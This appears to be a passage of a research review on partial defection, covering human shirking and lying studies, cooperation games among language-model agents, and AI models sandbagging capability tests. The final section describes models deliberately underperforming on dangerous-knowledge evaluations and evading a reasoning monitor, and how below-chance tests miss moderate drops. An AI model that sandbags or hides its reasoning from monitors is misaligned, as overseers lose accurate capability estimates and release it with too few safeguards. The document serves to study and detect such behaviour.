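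Many callers did not respond to the audit rate at all. At the site with no visible audits, 23 of the 39 callers in a survey made no more suspicious calls in the second full week than in the first, and 16 made more. Some of those increases were probably chance, because 9 of 27 callers also made more at the site where the visible audit rate stayed at 10%. Estimates that use only the differences in audit rates the company created are better evidence. By those estimates, each suspicious call that the company kept quiet about led to roughly 0.7 to 0.8 more the following week, over the whole experiment.

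The survey also asked callers whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them, and was a good place to work. Each unreported suspicious call was associated with 1.60 more suspicious calls the next week among callers with a below-average opinion of the company, and 0.89 more among those with a better opinion. Feeling badly treated may have made cheating easier to justify. However, opinions were not randomly assigned, and a caller who cheats every week would also produce a link between one week's suspicious calls and the next's, so the survey can't show that fairer treatment would have reduced cheating.

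Callers who thought it would be hard to find an equivalent job responded more strongly than the others (1.31 against 0.73), although the theory predicts that they would respond less because they had the most to lose if they were fired. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of these callers had poor job prospects because they had trouble controlling their impulses.

### Competition, sabotage and a surprise bonus

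Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, hired 81 people in Chicago to phone potential donors for a single shift. Two-thirds of the numbers on each caller's list were "cold", taken from telephone directories, and the rest were "warm", belonging to recent donors. Cold calls produced a pledge 0.6% of the time and warm calls 7.1%. Callers had to work through the list in order, but they could skip a cold number and report that they had called it. They had no reason to think anyone would check. After each shift, the researchers compared the lists with the phones' records.

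| Pay | Callers | Share who skipped at least one cold number and lied about it |
|---|---|---|
| $12 an hour | 16 | 50% |
| $8 an hour, plus $8 an hour for the better of two callers | 16 | 94% |
| $16 an hour, plus $8 an hour for the better of two callers | 32 | 69% |

Competition almost doubled the share of callers who cheated, but the cheating was mostly partial. In the second group, men skipped an average of six cold numbers and women 3.3. Callers in the whole experiment marked an average of 53 cold numbers as tried. Relative to that average, men skipped roughly 11% of the calls least likely to help them win, and women roughly 6%.

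Callers could also use the lists to hurt their rivals. A caller who skipped a cold number could mark it "no answer", which left it for the next caller, who in the competitive groups was the rival. The share who did this at least once rose from 31% with hourly pay to 63% with competition, although the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.077). Callers could do more damage by crossing off warm numbers they had not phoned, so that the rival could never use them. A caller who cared only about winning would have done this to every remaining warm number, but it happened in 0.6% of 3,301 opportunities.

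Callers in the third group learned on arrival that their basic pay was higher than advertised. Fewer of them cheated than did callers in the other competitive group (p = 0.052), and they obtained more donations than callers on hourly pay. Flory and colleagues think the callers were returning a favour. The evidence is only suggestive, since the groups were small and the third group still cheated somewhat more often than the group without competition.

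The 50% figure is for callers paid by the hour, who gained no money by skipping numbers. Some may have wanted to avoid tedious calls, and others may have made mistakes. A researcher who assumed that they would all be honest would have blamed competition for too much of the cheating. For the same reason, studies of AI agents need a comparison group without the incentive.

### Loafing in groups

People also make less effort when they work together, even without competition or pay for results. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked students, in groups of six, to clap and cheer as loudly as they could, alone or with others. Pairs produced 71% of the total sound pressure their members produced alone, groups of four 51%, and groups of six 40%.

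Some of this loss came from poor coordination, since voices can cancel each other out or peak at different moments. To measure effort separately, the researchers ran a second experiment in which students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a loud recording of people shouting. The students could not hear themselves or anyone else, so the researchers could make them believe others were shouting with them when they were shouting alone. They shouted at 82% of their solo level when they thought one other person had joined in, and at 74% when they thought five others had. Students who actually shouted together reached 66% in pairs and 36% in groups of six. Latané and colleagues conclude that reduced effort and poor coordination each caused about half of the loss.

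Latané and colleagues describe an earlier rope-pulling experiment by Ingham and colleagues that found a smaller effect. People pulled at 90% of their solo strength when they believed one other person was pulling, and at 85% when they believed two to six others were.

A purely selfish worker would cut effort far more than these reductions show. In the earlier example of a team with equal shares, each member of a group of six would put in only a sixth of the effort that is best for the team. The students who thought five others were shouting gave about three-quarters of their full effort, even though they weren't paid for making noise.

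Latané and colleagues suggest three reasons for loafing. People may expect others to slack and lower their own effort to keep things fair. They may aim for a level of noise that seems sufficient, which is easier to reach with help. Or they may see little point in trying hard when nobody can tell who did what. The last explanation overlaps with fatigue, because each student shouted alone and in groups and so had reason to save strength for the shouts that the researchers could attribute to them.

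Karau and Williams's 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies found loafing across many tasks and kinds of people. The average effect was about 0.44 standard deviations, which would put a typical person working collectively at the 33rd percentile of people working alone. *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, by Schimmel and Daniel, reports that people loaf less when others can identify and evaluate their work, when they find the task meaningful, and when the group is close-knit. It also cites a study in which people in China loafed less than people in the United States, so the amount of loafing is not a fixed human trait.

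### Who can see whom at the supermarket

Supermarket cashiers can hold back at their coworkers' expense, because customers join the shortest queue and the other cashiers end up serving more people when one works slowly. In *Peers at Work* (2006), Mas and Moretti used two years of scanner records to measure how many items each cashier scanned per second. The data covered 394 cashiers in six stores, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009). The cashiers' pay barely depended on their speed.

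Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague arrived, even though they could have slowed down and let the colleague deal with the queue. When the other cashiers on duty were people who usually worked 10% faster, a cashier's own speed rose by 1.7%. Almost all of the increase came from cashiers who were slower than average. Fast cashiers did not slow down noticeably when slow ones joined them.

The layout of the tills helps explain why. Each cashier faces some colleagues and has others behind them. Cashiers responded only to fast colleagues who could see them, which suggests that they were not simply inspired by the sight of fast work. A cashier's speed rose by about 4% when any colleague started work behind them, and fell by about 3% when one started work in front, facing away. Cashiers therefore used their colleagues' help to ease off a little, but only when those colleagues could not easily watch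 them.

The effect also depended on whether the cashiers knew each other. A fast colleague made no measurable difference to cashiers who had rarely shared a shift with that colleague. This suggests that cashiers worried about what colleagues would think of them or do later, which is similar to how reputation works in a repeated game.

The shifts were not random, so fast cashiers might have started work just as the store became busy. Mas and Moretti found no sign of this. For example, the mix of colleagues ten minutes later did not predict how fast a cashier worked now. They estimate that mixing fast and slow cashiers as well as possible would reduce the hours needed by only 0.2%. For this large chain, that would be worth about $2.5 million a year, before any wage increase to compensate cashiers for having less choice of shifts.

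### Lying a little

Partial defection also appears in what people report about themselves. In an experiment in *Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013), participants rolled a die in private and were paid based on the number they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could estimate how many people lied by comparing the reports with how often each number normally comes up.

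The calculation uses the lowest-paying number because nobody gains by falsely reporting it. If everyone were honest, a sixth of participants (16.7%) would report that number. If only about 6.5% do, only about 39% of those who rolled it told the truth. Since the rolls are random, the same percentage should apply to everyone, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that 39% of participants were fully honest. They also estimate that about 20% lied as much as possible. Many of the rest lied partially, by reporting a higher-paying number than they had rolled but not the highest-paying one.

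A later experiment by Pascual-Ezama and colleagues checked each person's report directly. According to Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty*, 172 volunteers rolled a virtual die on a website that secretly recorded the results, and 60% were less than fully honest. That is almost exactly the share the original estimate implies.

Partial lies are puzzling because the die-rollers ran no risk of punishment. One explanation is that people want to feel basically honest, which a person who rolls a 2 may find easier after reporting a 4 than after reporting a 6. The other is that people want to look honest to others. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, assume that people dislike being seen as cheats, and that this dislike grows with the amount others think they cheated by.

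Suppose each point on the die pays $1, 40% of people are always honest, and the other 60% always report a 6. Two-thirds of all reports are then 6s. Most of these are false, and an observer who sees a 6 should expect it to exaggerate the true roll by 2.25 points on average. Only honest people report a 5, so observers have no reason to suspect it. Anyone who would pay more than about 44 cents to avoid each point of suspected exaggeration therefore does better by reporting a 5 than a 6. As more people switch to 5, observers begin to suspect 5s too, and the population settles into a mixture of honest reports, partial lies and full lies.

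The two explanations predict different behaviour when the researcher can see the real number. Someone who lies partially to protect their self-image has no reason to change the size of the lie, while someone who does it to look honest gains nothing from keeping the lie small, since small and large lies are equally visible. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel tested this in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (2018) and found more partial lying when the researcher could not check the number. Some people even report less than they rolled when the stakes are low, giving up money to seem honest. Both findings favour the second explanation.

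But a wish to look honest can't explain everything, because some people also give up money to be honest. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The researchers conclude that to fit the evidence, a model must include both a preference for being honest and a preference for looking honest.

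People who want to avoid suspicion when they report their work choose claims that are better than the truth but still believable. A search for implausibly perfect reports will miss these claims, but comparing all the reports with the results expected from honest work can still reveal that something is wrong.

### When monitoring backfires

If people hold back partly because they feel badly treated, distrustful monitoring could make them hold back more. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). A worker had 120 points and chose how many to give up for an employer, who received two points for each one. The employer could require at least 10 points or set no minimum. In this version of the game, workers gave about 23 points on average when the employer set no minimum and 17.5 when the employer set one.

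A minimum of 10 forces a worker who would have given nothing to give 10, but it may also lead one who would have given 30 to give only 20. With equal numbers of both types, the gain and the loss cancel out, so this kind of control raises the total only if selfish workers are more common.

In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the game four times with 476 participants. Some people again gave less when the employer demanded a minimum, but this loss was smaller than in the original experiment and usually didn't cancel the benefit of the minimum.

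Monitoring can also harm parts of a job that nobody monitors. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. The checks improved accuracy only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but they made students less punctual even when penalties were mild. They did not affect theft, and about 10% of the students stole coins. Belot and Schröder interpret the lateness as retaliation for distrust. Such retaliation differs from the multitask problem described earlier, in which workers neglect unmeasured work because they are busy with measured work.

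The call-centre results limit such claims. False pledges were rarest when callers saw the most audits, so distrust did not outweigh deterrence there. The callers had known about the audits since they were hired and may have considered auditing normal.

More recent research on electronic monitoring is also mixed. A meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples, totalling about 23,000 people whose performance was tracked electronically by employers or experimenters. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. People had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less intrusive. An average near zero could still hide gains in some jobs and losses in others. Many kinds of monitoring also have no clear consequence for poor work, whereas the call centre made deductions.

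### What carries over to AI agents

These studies suggest several reasons why people shirk or refrain from shirking. Some of these reasons have recognisable counterparts in AI agents, although similar behaviour may have different causes.

Reputation is the closest match between human workers and AI agents. An agent's partners can keep records of its work and use them to decide how much to help it, just as cashiers remember which colleagues are slow. But an agent that doesn't remember earlier tasks has less reason to protect its record, unless its instructions or training make that record matter. Training can also produce something like a wish to look honest, for example when graders reward reviews that only seem thorough.

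Guilt is harder to compare. The honest die-rollers gave up money although nobody could catch them. A developer can train a model to behave similarly, for example by rewarding it for admitting that it skipped a test. This might give the model a stable tendency to be honest, but it would not show that the model feels anything. Overseers mainly need to know whether the tendency persists in unfamiliar tasks and when the agent has good evidence that nobody will check. The random checks described earlier can test this.

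Physical fatigue has no known counterpart in AI models. A model does not tire by its thousandth code review, so it has no need to save strength for the reviews that count. Limits on computing time can have a similar effect, though, because an agent with a fixed amount may use less of it on work that nobody will attribute to the agent. A model may also do worse late in a long task because it has trouble using everything in its record. That may look like tiredness, but it is a lack of ability, which a threat of punishment would not fix.

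Fairness is the most uncertain case. Language models learn from text by people, who often describe working less hard for an unfair employer, so a model might imitate this when its prompt describes unfair treatment. It might also give less help to a partner that gave too little. But a surprise bonus works on people because they want the money, and a model has no obvious equivalent if its training never made such a payment matter. The human evidence is no reason to assume that an agent will resent audits, but an operator could test for this by describing the same audits in trusting or distrustful terms and comparing the agent's work.

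Even where a cause of human shirking also applies to AI agents, the size of its effect may differ. Human workers have very different motives, which is why only some callers at the site without visible audits cheated more. A company that replaced those 39 callers with 39 copies of one model would lose much of that variety. If the copies received similar instructions and information, removing the audits might change nothing, or it might lead nearly all of them to cheat in the same way.

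## Holding back in groups of language-model agents

In most experiments on cooperation among language-model agents, copies of one model play a game for points, and each copy decides how much to contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with seven copies over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the agents.

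Before contributing, each agent also chose between two groups with separate pots. In one group, members could spend up to 20 more tokens on sanctions after contributing. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. The other group had no sanctions. Each agent would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts explained the rules without suggesting a goal.

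The researchers tested four ordinary models and five versions of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Average contribution | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 48.1 |
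| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 39.8 |

On average, o1-preview and o3-mini with low reasoning both contributed a little under half. But 95% of o1-preview's contributions were near one end of the scale or the other, while 93% of o3-mini's were in the middle, so only o3-mini was cooperating partially. These percentages pool all agents and rounds, so they don't show whether o1-preview's groups contained steady givers and steady free riders or agents that kept switching. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe its contributions as swinging back and forth, which suggests that agents kept switching.

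The models fell into four types. The ordinary models reached high contributions and sustained them, while o1-mini's contributions declined towards zero. With low or medium reasoning, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens. Contributions from o1-preview and from o3-mini with high reasoning were unstable.

The evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation is mixed. More reasoning raised o3-mini's average contribution, although the high setting also produced more free riding. o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini had only one run each, and the reasoning models differ from the others in more than reasoning. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which tested twelve freely downloadable models, offers a cleaner comparison. Asking one of them, Qwen3-8B, to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage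 points.

Reasoning may mainly make a model follow the payoffs more closely. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, an agent could accept an offer or reject it for a guaranteed 40 points. Only the one reasoning-trained model consistently rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. In a public goods game, an agent that maximizes its own payoff in each round contributes nothing.

The agents that contributed most did not earn most. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed five more tokens per round than GPT-4o agents but ended with about one fewer. Based on contributions alone, each Llama agent would have ended with about 51 tokens, four more than it did. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys four, so punishment probably explains the gap. Agents running o3-mini with high reasoning ended with fewer than the 40 tokens they would have had if none of them had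 contributed.

### When punishment lowers contributions

Among people, the option to punish usually raises contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether it also does so among agents, using six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5. "Level-k" refers to how many steps a player reasons ahead about the other players. Four agents played for ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each agent. Punishment lowered the six models' final contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens, whereas it raises them by about 12 tokens in comparable human experiments.

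One likely reason is that the agents often punished the wrong member. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Two of these models already punished high contributors more in the first round, so they can't have been retaliating. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people usually do. Teo treats this pattern as tentative because it changed with the wording of the prompt. The software also recorded unreadable replies as zero punishment, so the true amount of punishment may be higher.

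Bin Tareaf found a similar effect with other models. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of nine models, in one case by about half of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. Punishment deters partial defection only if agents who give less are more likely to be punished, so giving less is the safer choice where agents punish high contributors.

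The agents also differed from people in how their contributions changed over time. People in these games typically start by giving about half of their endowment and give less each round. But average contributions rose slightly for Qwen 2.5 models of every size, and seven of eleven models in Bin Tareaf's test gave more at the end than at the start. Teo concludes that the agents retrieve a fixed level of cooperation from training and do not revise it during the game.

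Alternatively, a group of copies might look unresponsive because it contains no free rider to respond to. When Teo asked the largest model how much it would give if the others gave a stated amount, its answer rose by 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each token added to that amount, a slope similar to that of people who cooperate conditionally. As shown earlier, agents that share a response rule with a slope below 1 can settle at a common level and stay there.

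The two experiments also differ in how much they show about individual agents. Teo compared the full spread of contributions with human data and found that no combination of settings closely matched it, because copies of one model contribute nearly the same amount. Bin Tareaf reports averages and their variation between runs, which don't show whether agents in the same group behaved differently.

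### Nine-tenths of a fair share

Some agents hold back at the end of a game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six agents started with 40 units each and chose to contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group collected 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a known probability. An equal share of the 120 units was 2 per round, or 20 in total.

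In groups made up of its own copies, Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Its agents thus contributed about 90% of an equal share, and their groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Their expected payoff was 10.9 units, compared with 20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always gave exactly 2. An overseer who saw only the average contribution would consider the two models almost equally cooperative. The paper also reports how often agents chose each amount in each round, which shows that the shortfall came in the last round.

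Qwen3-235B skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' equal shares would have been enough, so the skipping doesn't look like a calculated attempt to save that payment. GPT-5.6 Luna also skipped some last payments, but mostly ones the group did not need.

The shortfall disappeared when the researchers deleted two phrases from the prompt that hinted at an equal split. Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and its groups contributed far more than the target required. When the researchers instead used neutral wording and told the model that only its own final payoff mattered, it contributed 8.2 units.

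Choosing agents by their earnings can make such shortfalls more common, because the agent that gives least in a group always earns the most. The researchers simulated populations in which agents copy the models that earn more. With only six agents, this process favoured Qwen3-235B. When failure brought a 90% chance of losing everything, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the models were picked at random. With more than about seven agents, which met in changing groups, the process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A developer who keeps the best earner from a single team might therefore be selecting agents that hold back.

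### Taking slightly too much

Agents can also defect partially by taking too much from a shared resource. The best-known test is GovSim, a set of simulations from 2024 in which agents share a renewable resource. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), its main result was that most groups failed to preserve the resource.

In the GovSim fishery, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake recovers fully. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), the prompt had each agent first work out how its role and the task overlapped with those of the others. Each agent then took exactly 10 tons without any of them proposing it.

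Suppose one agent takes 12 tons every month and the other four keep taking 10. The second month begins with 96 tons, a difference that is easy to overlook. The third begins with 88 and the fourth with 72. By the fifth, the lake holds only 40 tons and the agents want 52. A small shortfall in the public goods game reduces the group's payoff in that round only, but here the damage grows every month until somebody cuts back.

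In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let agents set their fishing effort anywhere between 0 and 1. The agents did not know the formula that linked effort to results. They could punish each other, see how well others were doing, and vote on a shared rule. Each began with an altruistic or selfish belief set by its prompt.

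When fish reproduced quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often lasted all 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30. A reasoning model can therefore do well when preserving the resource also benefits it later. Some altruistic groups of smaller models failed because they caught so little that an agent starved.

When Gupta and colleagues also switched off parts of the system, groups that could vote on a rule but not learn from others' success lasted 27 rounds on average. Groups that could only learn from others' success lasted 18, and those that could do neither lasted 16. Voting gives agents a common standard for how much is too much, which may be what people with a slider lacked in the experiment described earlier. But copying successful agents can spread overfishing, since agents that take more do better at first.

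The results are survival times and total catches, which don't show whether a failed group contained one greedy agent or several that each took slightly too much. A run also ended when the first agent starved, so a short survival time can result from too much restraint as well as too little.

### Less effort or deference

None of these games measures effort, because contributing 20 tokens takes a model no more work than contributing 2. Studies of problem-solving teams come closer to testing whether agents loaf as people do, but a team's output per agent can fall for reasons other than loafing.

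Output per agent can fall as a team grows even if every agent works as hard as it would alone, because the agents' answers are redundant. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that output per agent falls faster with team size in debates between models than in human groups. It attributes this to correlated answers and explicitly does not claim that the agents loaf. The estimated correlations between agents range from 0.56 to 0.85. At a correlation of 0.7, five agents provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones.

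Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, claim to have found loafing. They asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long log. Every prompt also contained a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. In some prompts, they told the models that one or more named AI auditors would check the answer, though no auditors existed. When they named two or more, they added that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong code.

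The researchers surrounded the task with text from three existing benchmarks. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for two of them, SWE-bench (software problems) and Multi-Challenge (conversations).

| Auditors in the prompt | SWE-bench text: correct | SWE-bench text: gave the planted code | Multi-Challenge text: correct | Multi-Challenge text: gave the planted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
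| 1 | 97% | 3% | 25% | 7% |
| 2 | 23% | 74% | 9% | 57% |
| 5 | 37% | 60% | 8% | 53% |

Deference explains most of the fall in accuracy with the software text. A single auditor made almost no difference, but accuracy collapsed when the prompt described two auditors as agreeing on the wrong code. In many of these cases, GPT-5.4 still cited the evidence for the right code in its written reasoning, so it had done much of the work before giving the auditors' answer. Shehata and Li's "loafing rate" is the share of answers that adopt the planted code, so it measures deference more than effort.

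The result most likely to reflect reduced effort is the one with the conversation text and one auditor. Accuracy fell from 98% to 25% although nobody had endorsed the wrong code, and GPT-5.4 seldom adopted it. The model seems to have disengaged from the task. However, its written reasoning was just as thin without any auditors, when it was nearly always right. Shehata and Li acknowledge that they can't tell from a thin record whether a model did less work or just didn't write it down. Measuring the computation behind each answer would be a better test.

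The effect of group size doesn't look much like loafing either. In most of the affected cases, accuracy was lowest with two auditors and partly recovered with more. The effect also depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy never fell below 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the planted code. A team that adds reviewers should probably hide each reviewer's verdict from the others until all have finished, at least with models that defer this easily.

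### Finding the culprit and the cost of vigilance

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested whether agents notice when a teammate holds back. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, four agents running on GPT-5.4-mini had three minutes to make as many soups as possible. They moved and talked at the same time, so every message took attention away from cooking. In three-quarters of the 720 episodes, a hidden prompt made one agent misbehave about 30% of the time.

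The researchers tested three kinds of misbehaviour: promising to do one thing and doing another, taking over teammates' jobs, and leaving half-finished ingredients in inconvenient places. Half of the teams also received stronger instructions to identify the agent causing a problem and tell it what to do. The soup figures in the table are averages over 30 episodes per condition.

| Culprit | Teams that named it | Teams that named it and described the problem in one message | Soups, mild instructions | Soups, strong instructions |
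|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Broke its promises | 90% | 61% | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Took over others' jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaced ingredients | 97% | 31% | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams took about 30 actions longer to notice the agent that misplaced ingredients than to notice the other two, and that agent did the most damage. Teammates can see a broken promise as soon as the agent acts, but a misplaced ingredient causes a delay several steps later. In 64 of 90 episodes with this agent, teammates repeated the same request without adding new information. They kept addressing the right agent but didn't work out what it had done.

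The main results give naming rates (88% to 97%) only for teams that had a culprit. The culprit always had the job of delivering ingredients, so its teammates had ordinary reasons to address it. Without knowing how often teams blamed an innocent agent in that job, we can't tell how much of the naming rate reflects real detection.

The strong instructions produced false accusations. In healthy teams, agents treated ordinary delays as somebody's fault, and both the accuser and the accused had to stop work to deal with the accusation. Output in these teams fell by 3 soups, or 37.5%, while teams with the most damaging culprit gained 2.1 soups. The instructions therefore raise average output only if at least nearly 60% of teams contain such a culprit. If the three kinds of culprit are equally common, the threshold is about 73%.

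Heo and colleagues suggest monitoring the team's overall progress, such as its stock of ingredients, instead of prompting agents to talk more. A separate program could do this with a running score, like the cumulative sum described earlier, and interrupt the team only when the score crosses a threshold, so the agents could keep working through ordinary delays.

Teams recovered best from the agent that broke its promises, and in almost half of their corrections the agent making the correction took over the neglected work. That protects the team's output, but it also means the culprit loses nothing by holding back. The experiment could not test whether accusations deter agents from holding back, because the culprit's instructions did not let it change its behaviour in response.

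A more skilful partial defector would also be harder to catch. By the inverse-square rule, detecting an agent that misbehaves 3% of the time takes roughly a hundred times as many observations as detecting one that misbehaves 30% of the time. The kitchen agents could also see each other's actions, whereas a code reviewer's teammates often see only the finished review.

### From games to real work

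These experiments are weak evidence about how often agents hold back on real tasks. In some of them, prompts told agents to behave badly, including the agents that misbehaved in the kitchen and those that began by fishing selfishly. Such experiments can show how a team copes with a bad member, but not how often one appears.

The payoffs are also invented. A model has no use for tokens unless its prompt or training makes them matter, so its choices may reflect how it interprets the prompt. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about half of its units even when the group faced no risk and contributing could help nobody. It contributed almost nothing when the prompt used neutral wording and made its own payoff the only goal. Several models could identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given level of risk but kept contributing the same amount, so asking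 an agent about its incentives is a poor way to predict what it will do.

Prompt changes that carry no information can affect cooperation as much as the payoffs do. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the prompt listed two actions, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often. Of 71 changes of this kind, 8 had a significant effect. Teo gave the same sanction four different names. One model's final contribution was 10.3 tokens when the sanction was called a "deduction" and 5.9 when it was called "points". No name consistently raised or lowered contributions across models.

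The experiments are relevant despite their sensitivity to wording, because agents at work also act on prompts. In the programming experiment described earlier, one sentence about passing tests made agents much more likely to cheat. But a result from one prompt is weak evidence of a model's general tendencies, and even weaker evidence of other models' tendencies. Many of the models here are also small or old. Teo found that agents didn't cut their contributions when they knew they were in the last round, but cites a benchmark in which more capable models did defect at that point.

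A more direct test would give agents real work, such as reviewing code with planted bugs, and vary one condition at a time. Researchers could compare the same model working alone and in a team, or with and without a teammate that visibly skips steps. They would need to report each agent's results in each round, because agents that average 90% of the assigned work may fall slightly short every round, or may do all of it in most rounds and none in a few.

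## AI models that perform below their ability

Developers use test scores to decide how to handle an AI model. If a model does well on a test of dangerous knowledge, its developer may add safeguards before releasing it. A model that sandbags, or deliberately scores below its ability, partially defects against everyone who relies on the score. The harm comes mainly when people later release the model with fewer safeguards than it needs, since nobody needed the test answers themselves.

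An overseer normally finds a shortfall by comparing an agent's results with its honest success rate. Sandbagging also undermines this method, because the overseer often learns that rate from a test, and the agent may underperform on that test. *Propensities Please* (2026) says sandbagging is hard to detect partly because the shortfall is relative to a capability that may be unknown.

### Moderate drops and collapses

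Suppose a model can answer 85 of 100 four-option questions, and its developer adds safeguards if it gets 80 or more right. The model can avoid the safeguards by getting six questions wrong on purpose, and the resulting score of 79 wouldn't look suspicious because plenty of honest models would get it. Getting another sixty wrong would gain it nothing and would look very odd in a model that does well on similar tests.

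How evaluators run a test can also change a score by far more than six points. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took a test of unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With software that also preserved its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. An evaluator with only the first result would have underestimated the model by 37 points, without any sandbagging.

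### Models told to underperform

Much of the evidence on sandbagging comes from models that researchers told to do badly. Van der Weij and co-workers helped start this research in 2024. Cacioli (2026) recounts in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* that they showed leading models could score lower on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. This established that models were able to sandbag, but not that they were inclined to, because a model that underperforms on request is following its instructions.

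OpenAI has since tested newer models in a similar way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge when told to sandbag. At the error rates used earlier, an overseer who knew the honest score could detect a drop of that size with about 44 questions, but without that knowledge the lower score would look unremarkable.

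Reading a model's written reasoning might reveal why it answered badly. OpenAI had another model, called a monitor, search the reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Telling Astra only that its reasoning was monitored barely changed how much the monitor caught. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, quoted by Transformer, says the ability to monitor models' reasoning "has no good substitute now".

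Written reasoning can also make sandbagging look more common than it is. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote that they intended to underperform on programming tasks but then produced correct code. Sol likewise showed no sandbagging on OpenAI's software-engineering benchmark, even when told to sandbag.

### Clues in the answers

Neuropsychologists use two-option questions to test whether people are faking poor performance. Someone who doesn't know the answers will still get about half right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right must know some of the answers and be avoiding them.

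*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, so guessing would give a score of about 10%. With that instruction, no model scored significantly below 10% in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

This result had two causes. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring options E and F, regardless of which option was right, so its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E. Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the request was more specific. When told to pick the least likely option, they scored below 10% in almost every subject,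 and as low as 2.4%.

Even people who fake poor performance rarely score below chance. Testing for below-chance scores is also a poor way to detect moderate drops. In the example with 85 right answers, guessing would give 25, and a score is not clearly below chance until it falls to about 17. The model would have to get about 68 questions wrong on purpose before the test detected it, but only six deliberate errors were needed to avoid the safeguards.

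Because Llama had favored certain letters, Cacioli ran a follow-up test that gave the models 2,000 questions and rotated the options, so that each right answer moved to a different letter. When told to underperform, Llama chose E about half the time in both orders. With the options rotated, it was right 72% of the time when the answer was E and 4% when it was A.

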